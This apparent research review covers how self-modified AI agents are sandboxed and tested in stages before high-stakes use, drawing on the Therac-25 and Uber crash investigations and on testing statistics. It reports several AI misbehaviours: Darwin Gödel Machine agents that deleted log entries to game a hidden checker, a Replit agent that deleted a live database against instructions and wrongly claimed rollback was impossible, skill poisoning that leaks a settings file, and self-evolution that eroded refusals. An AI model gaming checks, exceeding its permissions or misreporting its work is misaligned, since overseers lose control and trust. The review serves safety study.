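# Sandboxing and Staged Testing of Self-Modified Autonomous Agents in High-Stakes Settings

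## What self-modified agents, sandboxes and staged tests are

Sandboxing and staged testing are ways of trying out a changed AI system before letting it act where it could do harm. They matter most when an AI made the change, because it's possible that no engineer has read it. For example, an AI coding agent might go through a warehouse robot's logs overnight and find that the arm it uses to fetch boxes loses time slowing down in front of each shelf. The agent rewrites the code that sets the arm's speed and tests it in a simulated warehouse, where the robot now fetches more boxes an hour. When the human pickers arrive in the morning, a supervisor has to decide whether the robot may run in the aisles where they walk. The supervisor can learn something from the simulation about how many boxes the robot fetches per hour, but perhaps nothing about what happens when a picker reaches across the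 arm for a dropped label.

The warehouse example is invented, but researchers have built most of its parts. In *Embodied Turing Machines* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues had coding agents write and debug a library of robot control code without human involvement. The agents merged a change only if it improved results without breaking other tasks, and the finished code succeeded in 70.24% of attempts at 42 simulated two-armed tasks. In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026), coding agents worked on a robot's skills for 123 rounds, and every change had to pass physical tests in simulation before the robot used it.

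*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the overnight part of the story. Its agent, a language model with 27 billion parameters, does household tasks in a text-only environment by day and modifies itself at night. One night it found that 1,366 of its 4,418 practice steps had ended without an action because it had kept reasoning until it reached the reply length limit. It rewrote one block of its weights (the numbers that training sets inside a neural network), compared the edited and unedited versions in 13 paired tests, and kept the edit after a final check on 256 tasks it could not practise on. The night's work took 7.7 hours on a single graphics processor. On tasks outside its practice set, the share it completed rose from 41.6% to 45.2%. This modest gain came from the only edit the agent kept in four nights.

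These results come from simulated or text-only worlds, but work on real machines has also started. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, describes a system called ENPIRE in which coding agents modify a robot's training software based on evidence from robot experiments.

### Agents, parents and candidates

An agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps, repeatedly acting and observing the result. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) divides such a system into an underlying language model, a context (its instructions and memory), a set of tools, and an architecture that fixes the order in which the parts run. Roboticists often use a coarser division between the learned model and the *harness*, which is everything around the model, including prompts, memory, stored skills and controller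 code. This distinction is useful because much self-modification leaves the model unchanged, and even editing a text file can make an agent behave quite differently.

A self-modified agent is one whose retained code, memory, tools, training procedure or weights were changed by the agent itself or by another AI agent working on it. This is wider than Gao and colleagues' definition of a self-evolving agent, which must change based on its own experience. Under a narrow definition, the warehouse robot might not count, because the coding agent is a separate program from the robot's controller. The wider definition includes the robot because it makes no difference to the supervisor which program wrote the new code.

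The parent is the version now in use, and the candidate is the changed version that might replace it. Most testing in this field compares the two. Fan and colleagues ran the edited and unedited agents on the same tasks with the same random seeds, so that any difference in scores came from the edit and not from an easier set of tasks. Such a comparison shows whether the candidate is better than the parent, but if the parent was unsafe, a better candidate may be unsafe too.

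### Adjusting, keeping a change, and changing how changes are made

A robot that finds a pallet in its way and plans a route around it has adjusted within a task. The adjustment ends when the task does, so the robot that runs the next morning is still the version people tested. If the robot instead writes into its memory that aisle seven is usually blocked, and its route planner uses that note a week later, the change has outlasted the task. The robot is then a new version, even if it has no new version number.

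An agent can also change how it improves itself, including how it diagnoses failures, how it trains, and which tests a candidate must pass. For example, a robot might drop a slow braking test because candidates rarely fail it. Its own driving stays the same, so a driving test would show no problem, but every later candidate reaches the supervisor with less evidence that it brakes properly.

In *Who Improves the Robot?*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) use these differences to sort robots into six levels. L0 covers systems that retain no changes of their own and those that improve only because people correct them or label their data. L1 to L4 depend on what the system changes and how far the improvement extends.

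| What the system changes and keeps | Gain on the same task | Gain across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| How it acts | L1 | L3 |
| How it acts and how it improves | L2 | L4 |

Zhou and colleagues define a task as a sequence of skills. Taking a cup from a table or from the top of a cabinet is the same task, since both need only a grasp. Taking the cup out of a closed cabinet is a different task, because the robot has to open the door first. L5 requires everything in L4, plus proof of recursive gain. Each revised improvement procedure must produce a better system than the previous procedure did from the same starting point and on the same budget, as measured by an evaluator the robot cannot read or alter. Zhou and colleagues found no robot in the literature that had shown this.

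Yang and Xu (2026), in *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, then tried to reach these levels with a simulated six-axis arm. They froze its language model and let the system rewrite only the text that the model reads. The rewritten texts passed between 18 and 42 more of 99 held-out episodes (trials on kinds of task the improvement procedure had never seen) than the starting text did, which is enough for L3. The system also rewrote its own method of improvement once, but with only three runs for each method, Yang and Xu could not tell whether the new one was better, so L4 stayed open. The system missed L5 because texts from the new method led the arm to touch the table in two held-out episodes, while texts from the old method never did, and Yang and Xu had decided in advance not to allow such a result. Two episodes is a small count, but the average score rose under the new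 method while the one measure of safety got worse, so anyone looking only at the score would have kept the change.

The levels measure how far improvement reaches, not how dangerous an agent is. An L1 robot that has learned to swing its arm faster past a shelf can break someone's wrist, which a far more inventive program can't do if it runs only in a simulator.

Writers also disagree on vocabulary. In *Self-evolving Embodied AI*, Feng, Wang and Zhu (2026) call a system *adaptive* if it changes its behaviour within a given design and *self-evolving* if it alters the design, for instance how its memory is organised. By that definition, an update to the model's weights is only adaptive. For testing, though, a lasting update to the weights produces a new candidate like any other, so the useful question about an "adaptive" product is whether its changes persist.

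### Three meanings of "sandbox"

In computer security, a sandbox isolates untrusted software. The *Sandbox* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a highly controlled environment in which an application has only an essential set of permissions, usually without access to the file system or the network. A sandbox in this sense keeps a program from reaching anything valuable, whether or not the program is being tested.

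AI researchers also use "sandbox" to mean a simulated test world, where an agent can drive, grasp objects or prescribe treatment without consequences outside the computer. They use these simulations to study how the agent behaves, and the simulations may or may not also isolate it.

Lawyers and regulators use "sandbox" to mean a supervised trial. The European Union's AI Act defines an "AI regulatory sandbox" as a controlled framework, set up by a public authority, in which a company may develop and test an innovative system for a limited time under supervision, where appropriate in real-world conditions (European Commission, *Article 3*). National authorities have until 2 August 2027 to set up their sandboxes, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). A legal sandbox may relax a rule during the trial, and real customers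 or patients may take part. EU member states agreed common principles for such trials in December 2026, including procedures to suspend or end an experiment that could cause harm, as The Brussels Times reported in *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026).

Utah is running a supervised legal trial in which an AI from a company called Nolla Health may write first prescriptions for acne. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for twelve months, relaxes certain rules for the company, and states that it does not endorse or approve the technology. A firm that advertises itself as "tested in a regulatory sandbox" may therefore have shown rather little about its software, though a good deal about its conduct under supervision.

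Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) object in *AI Sandboxes* that the shared name gives a reviewer little basis for judging the evidence, since each kind of sandbox supports different conclusions. From here on, "sandbox" alone means a bounded, monitored environment that limits the harm a system can do while it runs, and the legal kind is always called a regulatory sandbox. This definition combines the boundary from computer security with the measurement from simulated test worlds. It is close to the one Singh and colleagues use, which they also break down into formal components. A locked cage holding a real robot, with dummy boxes, force sensors and an emergency stop, is a sandbox in this sense, but a simulated warehouse does not qualify if the computer running it can also send commands to the real robots.

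A *simulator* is a computer model of the world that calculates the consequences of an agent's actions. If the agent pushes a simulated box, the model uses friction equations to calculate how far it slides, which may not be how far a real box would slide. A *digital twin* is a model of one particular machine, site or patient, fed with data from the original. A warehouse's digital twin would include the pallets that are there this morning, while a general simulator would include typical ones. Singh and colleagues warn that the data link can also give an attacker a way in.

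*Staged testing* is a sequence of tests in which a system must pass each stage before the next adds realism or authority. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a trial with three such stages of physician review. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. *Release* is permission to operate in the real world under stated conditions, such as staying in one aisle and moving at walking pace. The decision to release a candidate is separate from the decision to accept it as the new parent.

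### What makes a setting high-stakes

A setting is high-stakes when a wrong action can injure people, harm patients or cut off an essential service, and the damage may be irreversible. This definition largely overlaps with the AI Act's legal term "serious incident", which includes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to property or the environment.

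The stakes depend more on the setting than on the agent. The same speed routine is harmless in a locked hall at night but dangerous at six in the morning. When a coding agent restyles a web page, its mistakes matter little because someone can restore yesterday's page in a minute. If the same agent has write access to the controller of a pumping station, its mistakes may reach the water supply before anyone can undo them. Luo and colleagues point out that rolling back software does not repair a damaged object.

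### From the edit to live operation

Each new version of the agent starts in a sandbox rather than on the warehouse floor, where testing would show its behaviour most quickly but failures could harm people. The tests it must pass depend on what the agent edited, since a change to a memory file and a change to the weights can each unintentionally weaken safe behaviour.

The tests inside the sandbox grow more realistic. Singh and colleagues begin with an offline benchmark, where the inputs are fixed and the candidate's actions change nothing. Next is simulation, where the candidate's actions affect its next inputs. Software-in-the-loop testing connects the real control software to the simulated world, and hardware-in-the-loop testing adds real devices, so a late command can move a real motor. The last stages are a supervised field trial and then monitoring for as long as the system is in use.

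An acceptance gate, the rule that decides whether the candidate replaces its parent, needs evidence from tests that the agent could not see or tune itself to. It also has to catch regressions, cases that the parent handled correctly and the candidate fails. Later trials differ by field. A robot, a car or an aircraft can go from simulator to test track to a supervised run. A hospital can run a silent trial, in which the system works on live cases but the doctors making the decisions never see its output.

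A candidate that does well in simulation may still fail on the warehouse floor. For example, a gripper that holds every simulated carton may drop a dusty real one. Engineers call this difference the simulation-to-reality gap. Because of it, the candidate begins live operation with narrow authority. The warehouse robot might get one aisle, at low speed, with a person watching. A monitor checks whether the robot's next action could lead to an unsafe state, and if so, a trusted backup controller takes over. This arrangement is known as runtime assurance. The operator also keeps the parent so that it can roll back to the earlier software after a fault.

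In regulated fields, the law also covers changes to a system. Under the AI Act, a change that the maker did not foresee in the original assessment can count as a "substantial modification" if it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can approve a predetermined change control plan, in which a maker lists the changes it may release later and how it will test each one. Such a plan suits a maker that knows roughly what it will change, so it is harder to write for an agent that finds its own changes.

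## Why testing a modified agent live can do lasting harm

Modifying an agent can introduce a fault that nobody knows about, and a live trial exposes people to it. Some of the resulting harm is permanent, and restoring the old software does not heal a patient, mend a machine or recover lost data. A modified agent should therefore go through every useful test that can't hurt anyone before any test that could.

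Each step of this argument can fail in particular cases. A new colour for a status light probably adds no dangerous fault, a trial in an empty hall exposes nobody, and a dropped box of towels can go back on the shelf. The argument is strong when all the steps hold, as they did in two accidents that investigators have documented in detail. In both accidents, the changes had been made by people, not AI systems.

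### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), installed eleven. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses (Leveson and Turner, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, 1993).

AECL had built the software partly from routines written for two older machines, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20. The Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, devices that stop the beam from turning on in an unsafe configuration whatever the software does. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these in the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead.

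The machine's X-ray mode used an electron current about 100 times stronger than its electron mode, because a target and a filter stood between the beam and the patient. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. If an operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons within about eight seconds, the program could miss part of the correction, because it spent those seconds setting magnets and stopped checking for edits after the first step. One routine then moved the turntable to the electron position while another kept the beam settings for X-rays.

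In March 1986 an experienced operator in Tyler, Texas, made this correction. The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's documentation did not explain. It also showed a dose far below the prescribed one, so the operator pressed the key to continue. The patient should have received 180 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), but later simulations indicated that he received between 16,500 and 25,000. He lost the use of his left arm and both legs, and died five months later. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the malfunction. The hospital put it back into service on 7 April, and four days later it overdosed a second patient, who died on 1 May.

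The Tyler machine had treated more than 500 patients over two years before the first of these overdoses. The fault depended on typing speed, and the hospital's physicist had to practise before he could trigger it at will.

The Therac-20 contained the same bug but had injured nobody. At the University of Chicago, it blew fuses and tripped breakers as often as three times a week whenever a new class of students used it. A physicist there found that the students' unusual edits to the settings triggered the bug, and that the protective circuits then kept the beam off. The reused code had looked safe partly because of hardware that AECL left out of the Therac-25.

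A different bug caused the last overdose, in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The program checked the turntable's position only when a certain counter was above zero. The counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th step it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. If the operator pressed a button at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable in the wrong place. The patient was prescribed 86 rads and may have received 8,000 to 10,000.

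An earlier repair had also given people false confidence. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, AECL suspected a faulty switch, though its engineers could not reproduce the failure. AECL changed how the machine sensed the turntable's position and told hospitals that safety had improved at least 100,000-fold. That December, a patient in Yakima developed striped burns. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the new safety devices and AECL's figure had kept staff from believing there had been an overdose.

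### The Tempe crash

Uber's test car lost a safeguard in a similar way. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

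The sensors on Uber's test car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the car hit her at 39 miles per hour. The software kept changing its classification of her, between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of where she had been, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It calculated that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, and then delayed braking for one second because Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres.

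Volvo had fitted the car with its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

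Uber had also removed a human safeguard by cutting the number of employees in each test car from two to one in the autumn of 2017. The operator that night was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB gave her distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators, the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak supervision of such tests.

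The car was already in a supervised trial, but such a trial gives no protection if the supervision fails. In both accidents, the designers of the new system gave up a safeguard that made little difference on an ordinary day. An agent looking for speed could easily do the same, for example by deleting a check that takes half a second and almost never finds anything. Separate hardware is harder for an agent to remove, but Leveson observed in *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written thirty years after the accidents, that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. If an agent can edit that software, the backup is no longer independent of the agent.

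### What a rollback can restore

When Uber's engineers simulated the crash with a repaired version of the software from September 2018, the simulated car detected the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. The repair may protect later pedestrians, but it could not help the woman hit in Tempe, just as AECL's corrections could not help the patients already injured.

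Lost data is sometimes recoverable. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted the live database of an app he was building, despite instructions to make no changes. According to the agent's messages, a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one and got the data back. This is a customer's account, so it carries less weight than the two investigations, and the agent was working on Lemkin's app, not on its own code. The recovery worked because a copy of the data survived. Even a perfect copy can't undo what people or machines did while the data was missing, such as giving a patient a drug because the allergy record was gone.

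Physical trials are also hard to repeat. In a simulator, an engineer can restart a failed trial from the same position. Zhou and colleagues point out that on a real robot, resetting the system is expensive, hardware can break, and the robot records only part of what happened. A live failure may therefore do damage without showing clearly what caused it.

Neither accident shows how often an agent's changes to itself lead to injuries. The self-modified agents described in the previous section worked mostly in simulated or text-only environments, where they could not injure anyone, so the absence of injuries is weak evidence of how they would behave in a hospital ward or a warehouse.

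### How many clean trials rule out a rare fault

Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 1,000 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the system's failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000.

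Suppose the warehouse robot's new speed routine injures a picker once in every 10,000 fetches on average. The robot has a 90% chance of completing 1,000 fetches without an injury, and a 37% chance of completing 10,000. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 fetches without an injury. If one injury occurs, the tester needs about 47,400 fetches in total.

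If the fault exists, 30,000 live fetches will injure three people on average. A live trial long enough to rule out a rare fault is therefore long enough to cause the harm several times. Running the same 30,000 fetches in a simulator injures nobody, but can rule out only faults that the simulator can reproduce.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far automated cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013 and 32,719 people died, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by this rate gives 275 million miles, which matches the exact formula. Driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, 100 cars would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

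The calculation is correct given its inputs, but a commentator on the website Driverless Future objects that Kalra and Paddock counted deaths rather than fatal crashes. A car's failure is a crash, and one crash can kill several people. The commentator cites 32,166 fatal crashes and 35,091 deaths. The objection is reasonable but changes little, because applying that ratio raises the RAND estimate only to roughly 300 million miles.

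Both figures assume that no one dies during the test. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a death rate of this size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so a little under 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars cause no more of them than human drivers do. Road testing can therefore provide useful evidence about injuries much sooner than about deaths.

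Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. If every trip covered the whole 11.2-mile loop, they had driven 560,000 miles there. By the 3/*n* rule, driving that far without a death could rule out only death rates more than about 490 times that of human drivers.

Even this is generous, because the rule assumes independent trials. A car that passes the same empty median 50,000 times has not faced 50,000 different situations. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how an assessor can instead state how much they doubt independence and get a more cautious bound on the failure rate that accounts for that doubt.

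The rule is also a quick check on claims of extreme safety. AECL's 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justification. If that was the chance per treatment, supporting it by testing alone would have taken 300 billion treatments without that error.

### Why a change can void earlier evidence

The 3/*n* rule works only if *p* stays the same across all *n* trials. A modification can change *p*, in which case the earlier trials measured only the old value. If the warehouse agent rewrites its speed routine after 29,000 clean fetches and then completes 1,000 more, the modified version strictly has a record of 1,000 fetches, not 30,000. An agent that modifies itself every night may never run one version long enough to rule out a rare fault in live use.

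In a December 2025 discussion on a system safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor defended calculations like RAND's because some claims of safety fail even in the best possible case, where nothing changes and all the evidence is certainly relevant. The contributor also thought a more realistic calculation would begin with the confidence engineers already have before the first mile, since nobody develops a car without taking precautions.

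Discarding the parent agent's whole record after a small change seems wasteful. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, note that engineers have long used the failure history of older mechanical systems to assess new ones. They propose a cautious statistical method for doing the same with software that people believe to be better than what it replaces.

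For example, suppose an engineer is 95% sure that the parent injures someone less than once in 10,000 fetches, and 90% sure that the candidate is no worse than the parent. The candidate can exceed the limit only if at least one of these beliefs is wrong, and the probability of that is at most 5% plus 10%, or 15%. The engineer can therefore be at least 85% sure that the candidate is within the limit before it makes any live fetches.

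Much then depends on where the 90% comes from. It might come from evidence that the edit cannot affect other parts of the program, that the candidate repeats the parent's successes on the same tests, and that the job and the surrounding safeguards are unchanged. The Therac-25 would have failed the last condition. A hope that the agent's changes are usually improvements is much weaker support, particularly if nobody has read the code.

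After the Tyler accidents, AECL did not plan to apply its new test procedure to later software changes. The FDA replied that "rigorous testing must be performed each time a modification is made", to make sure that the change did not harm safety elsewhere in the system. Testers also have to read test results carefully. A table that AECL submitted in 1987 seemed to show that its fix for the Tyler bug did not work, but AECL explained that a technician had filled in the form incorrectly.

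### The cost of refusing live trials

Refusing every live trial can also hurt people. Suppose the parent robot injures someone once in 5,000 fetches and the candidate once in 10,000. Using the parent for another 30,000 fetches while engineers test the candidate elsewhere would lead to six injuries instead of three. The people hurt by the delay are harder to identify than a patient with a radiation burn, but their injuries can be just as permanent.

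The same reasoning applies to automated cars. Kalra and Paddock put US road deaths at roughly 32,000 a year and attribute more than 90% of crashes to human error. If automated cars would be safer, more people would die under a rule that kept them off the road until they had driven 275 million miles without a death. The rule might also be impossible to meet without the driving it forbids. Kalra and Paddock call extensive testing on public roads essential because real traffic is too varied and unpredictable to recreate in a laboratory.

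Regulators faced a version of this choice with the Therac-25, which treated cancer patients but injured some of them. In February 1987 the FDA asked AECL to recommend that hospitals stop using it for routine treatment. Hospitals could still use it, with extreme care, for patients whose need outweighed the risk. Leveson and Turner conclude that science and engineering alone cannot settle when to forbid a device that also saves lives.

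The harm caused by delay is a good reason to run live trials, but a weak reason to skip the tests that come before them. The comparison of six injuries with three assumes that the candidate is safer, but nobody knows that about an untested change. If the candidate were less safe, the same calculation would favour waiting. Earlier tests cannot establish a rate of 1 in 10,000 for every kind of fault, but they can catch the many faults that appear within the first few hundred attempts, without injuring anyone.

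Some faults will still appear only in real use. Edward Miller, the FDA official who dealt with the Therac-25, thought testing was unlikely to find every error that depends on the precise timing of an operator's actions. The machines had run for thousands of hours in the factory and in hospitals without an accident. Miller concluded that designers must prevent failures from becoming catastrophes.

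This favours live trials that can reveal a fault without harming anyone. Testing an update on one robot in one aisle exposes fewer people than sending it to a whole fleet at once, which is how computers around the world received the update that caused the CrowdStrike outage of 2024. An independent safeguard helps even more. Hospital staff in Tyler discovered the typing fault after it had overdosed two patients, while the students in Chicago triggered it repeatedly and only blew fuses.

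## How agents change themselves and how safe behaviour can be lost

When an agent modifies itself, a safeguard can disappear without anyone deciding to remove it, whereas AECL's engineers knew which safeguards they were leaving out of the Therac-25. How the safeguard is lost depends on which part of the agent changed. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, sorts the changeable parts into model weights, memory, tools and skills, and workflow (the program that decides which steps run and in what order). Some agents can also change the procedure that trains or improves them.

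Changes to all these parts follow much the same cycle. The agent works on a task, leaves a record, and receives feedback on the result. An update mechanism uses the record and the feedback to propose changes. A selection rule picks at most one change, and the system stores any change picked for later use.

Chen and colleagues warn that a stored change can cause harm even if it was correct when the agent made it. For example, if the warehouse robot notes at night that it can take a corner at full speed, following that note becomes dangerous once the pickers arrive.

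### Memory, tools and skills

ReasoningBank is a memory system that turns the records of finished tasks into short written strategies. When a similar task comes up, it adds the most relevant strategies to the model's instructions. A bad strategy can therefore affect every later task that resembles the first, and the system then uses the records of those tasks to write new strategies.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ReasoningBank and a similar system on web tasks and simulated household chores. The agents built up their memories from harmless tasks only, but with all seven models they then carried out more harmful requests than before. With GPT-4o on the web tasks, the share of harmful requests carried out rose from 37% to 51%. It was 38% when the researchers replaced the strategies with neutral text of the same length,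 so the strategies' content caused the increase, not the longer instructions.

Zhao and colleagues think this happened because the strategies described how to finish tasks but never when to refuse them. They also read the cases that had turned from safe to unsafe. In about a quarter of GPT-4o's household cases, the memory had mainly helped the agent format its output correctly, so a harmful attempt that used to fail now worked. In those cases, the agent had become more competent but was perhaps no less cautious than before.

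A skill is a saved procedure, usually a text file, that an agent can follow again. AutoSkill, for example, saves reusable procedures from records of an agent's work. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a fault can spread through saved skills. A user asks a coding agent for a script that sends a project's local settings file to a team address, and tells it to save the script as the standard. Much later, someone asks only for the standard scripts, and the agent sets up one that sends their settings file to an outside address.

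Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of coding agents and skill-learning methods. Each agent worked through nine malicious tasks and nine related harmless ones, then did three harmless tasks in a new session that kept only its skills from the first. All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 did harm there. On average, harm occurred in 13.1% of the new session's tasks, compared with 1.5% when the earlier tasks had all been harmless.

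This result seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' because the two experiments measured different things. Harmless experience rarely made Mao's agents cause harm unprompted, but it made Zhao's agents more willing to obey a harmful request. A tester would need cases with and without harmful requests to notice both problems.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

An agent can also rewrite its own program. In the 2000s the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that changes its code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for modern AI systems, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with test scores. Their system starts from one simple coding agent, which consists of a fixed language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. It then repeats five steps:

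1. **Pick a parent.** The system draws an agent from an archive of all the working versions so far. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. **Diagnose failures.** The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs and proposes one feature to add.
3. **Rewrite the code.** The parent adds the feature to its own program, which produces a new agent.
4. **Score the new agent.** It attempts 10 coding tasks and, if it can still edit code, 50 more. On one of the two benchmarks, the most promising agents go on to a total of 200.
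5. **Keep it.** Any agent that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real Python projects, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned, among other things, to replace a single passage instead of a whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one.

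Keeping weak agents helped, because two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored lower than their own parents. But keeping them also lets faults survive. If a rewrite removes a safety check that has no effect on coding scores, the new agent enters the archive and its descendants lack the check until a later rewrite happens to restore it. Zhang and colleagues ran everything in isolated environments with time limits and saw no harmful behaviour, but the scores that guided the search measured only coding.

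In a further experiment, the language model sometimes invented test runs and their results, and the researchers asked the system to fix this. They scored each agent with a hidden program that searched its logs for signs of invented runs. After only two rewrites, one line of agents got a perfect score without solving the problem. It had removed the log entries that the program relied on, despite an instruction to leave them alone. Such cheating was more common when the agents could see the scoring program, but hiding it did not always prevent cheating, because the agents could still edit the code that produced the evidence.

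### The Mendel Gödel Machine and other successors

The Darwin Gödel Machine bases each rewrite on a single agent's failures and chooses parents mainly by their own scores. A 2026 successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, instead chooses parents by how well their descendants have done. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps this selection method and gives the agent more evidence for each rewrite. An agent can compare its own attempts at two tasks to find a recurring weakness. It can also study how an agent from another line handled a task that the first agent failed, and adapt that approach to its own code.

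With the same model and the same 200 evaluations, the Mendel version raised the score on 60 Polyglot tasks from 50.8% to 93.2%, while the Huxley version reached 77.9%. The researchers then tested both agents on part of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that neither had practised on. The starting agent solved 16.7% of the tasks, the Mendel agent 26.7% and the Huxley agent 13.3%. The Huxley agent's drop is small enough to be chance, but it could not be seen in the practice benchmark, where the agent's score had risen by 27 points.

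Neither number measures safety, and Liu and colleagues did no dedicated safety audit of the agents. They note that a bad self-edit can persist in later descendants. Better search makes this problem more pressing, because a line that improves quickly will have more descendants to inherit its flaws.

### Weights and the training procedure

In Absolute-Zero, a language model sets itself coding problems, tries to solve them, and trains on the results, which changes its weights. A fault in the weights is harder to trace than one in a skill file because there is no sentence to find and delete. Each round of training starts from the weights left by the previous one, so small losses of safe behaviour can add up.

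In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran Absolute-Zero for 200 training steps and tested the model's safety every ten steps. The share of safe answers to harmful requests drifted down over the run, even though the system was only practising coding. A final check on unseen tasks, like the one the household agent passed before keeping its overnight edit, would detect this kind of drift only if it included requests the agent should refuse.

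An agent that can edit its training or improvement procedure can affect its future versions. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine so that the part that proposes and makes changes can also be changed. This part receives the agent's code and the results of earlier evaluations, and the system keeps the whole rewritten program, including any new method of improvement. The agents gave themselves a lasting memory and a way to track performance. The improvement methods they developed while working on paper reviewing and robot training also worked when the researchers applied them to grading mathematics solutions.

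The robot task was to write reward functions, the formulas that score a robot's behaviour while it trains. If a formula rewards speed and leaves out distance from people, every robot trained with it may learn to pass too close to them. A flaw in the improvement method could spread further, since useful methods evidently carry over from one field to another. In their main experiments, the researchers did not let the agents change how the system chose parent agents or scored results.

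### The misevolution experiments

Shao and colleagues use "misevolution" for cases where an agent's changes to itself lead to undesirable or harmful results that nobody intended. They looked for it in changes to the agent's memory, tools and workflow, as well as its model. The table gives their main results for memory, tools and workflow.

| Part changed | System and model | What the test measured | Before | After |
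|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | SE-Agent with Qwen3-Coder-480B | Requests for harmful code refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Memory | SE-Agent with Qwen3-Coder-480B | Requests for harmful code carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Memory | AgentNet's memory with seven models | Unsafe answers in 40 cases from sales, service, medicine and finance | 0% | 71.8% on average |
| Tools | Self-written tools with eight models | Unsafe handling of a later, sensitive task | No figure | 65.5% on average |
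| Tools | Downloaded code with six models | Malicious code refused | No figure | 0.27% to 7.28% |
| Workflow | AFlow with Qwen2.5-72B | Requests for harmful code refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Workflow | AFlow with Qwen2.5-72B | Requests for harmful code carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% |

Safety fell in every model that had trained on data it generated itself. These were several Absolute-Zero models with 7 or 14 billion parameters and AgentGen, which uses a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. SEAgent, a computer-use agent that plans its own training tasks, refused harmful instructions and avoided fake login pages before it trained itself, but afterwards it followed the instructions and clicked on the pages. Extra safety training raised one Absolute-Zero model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

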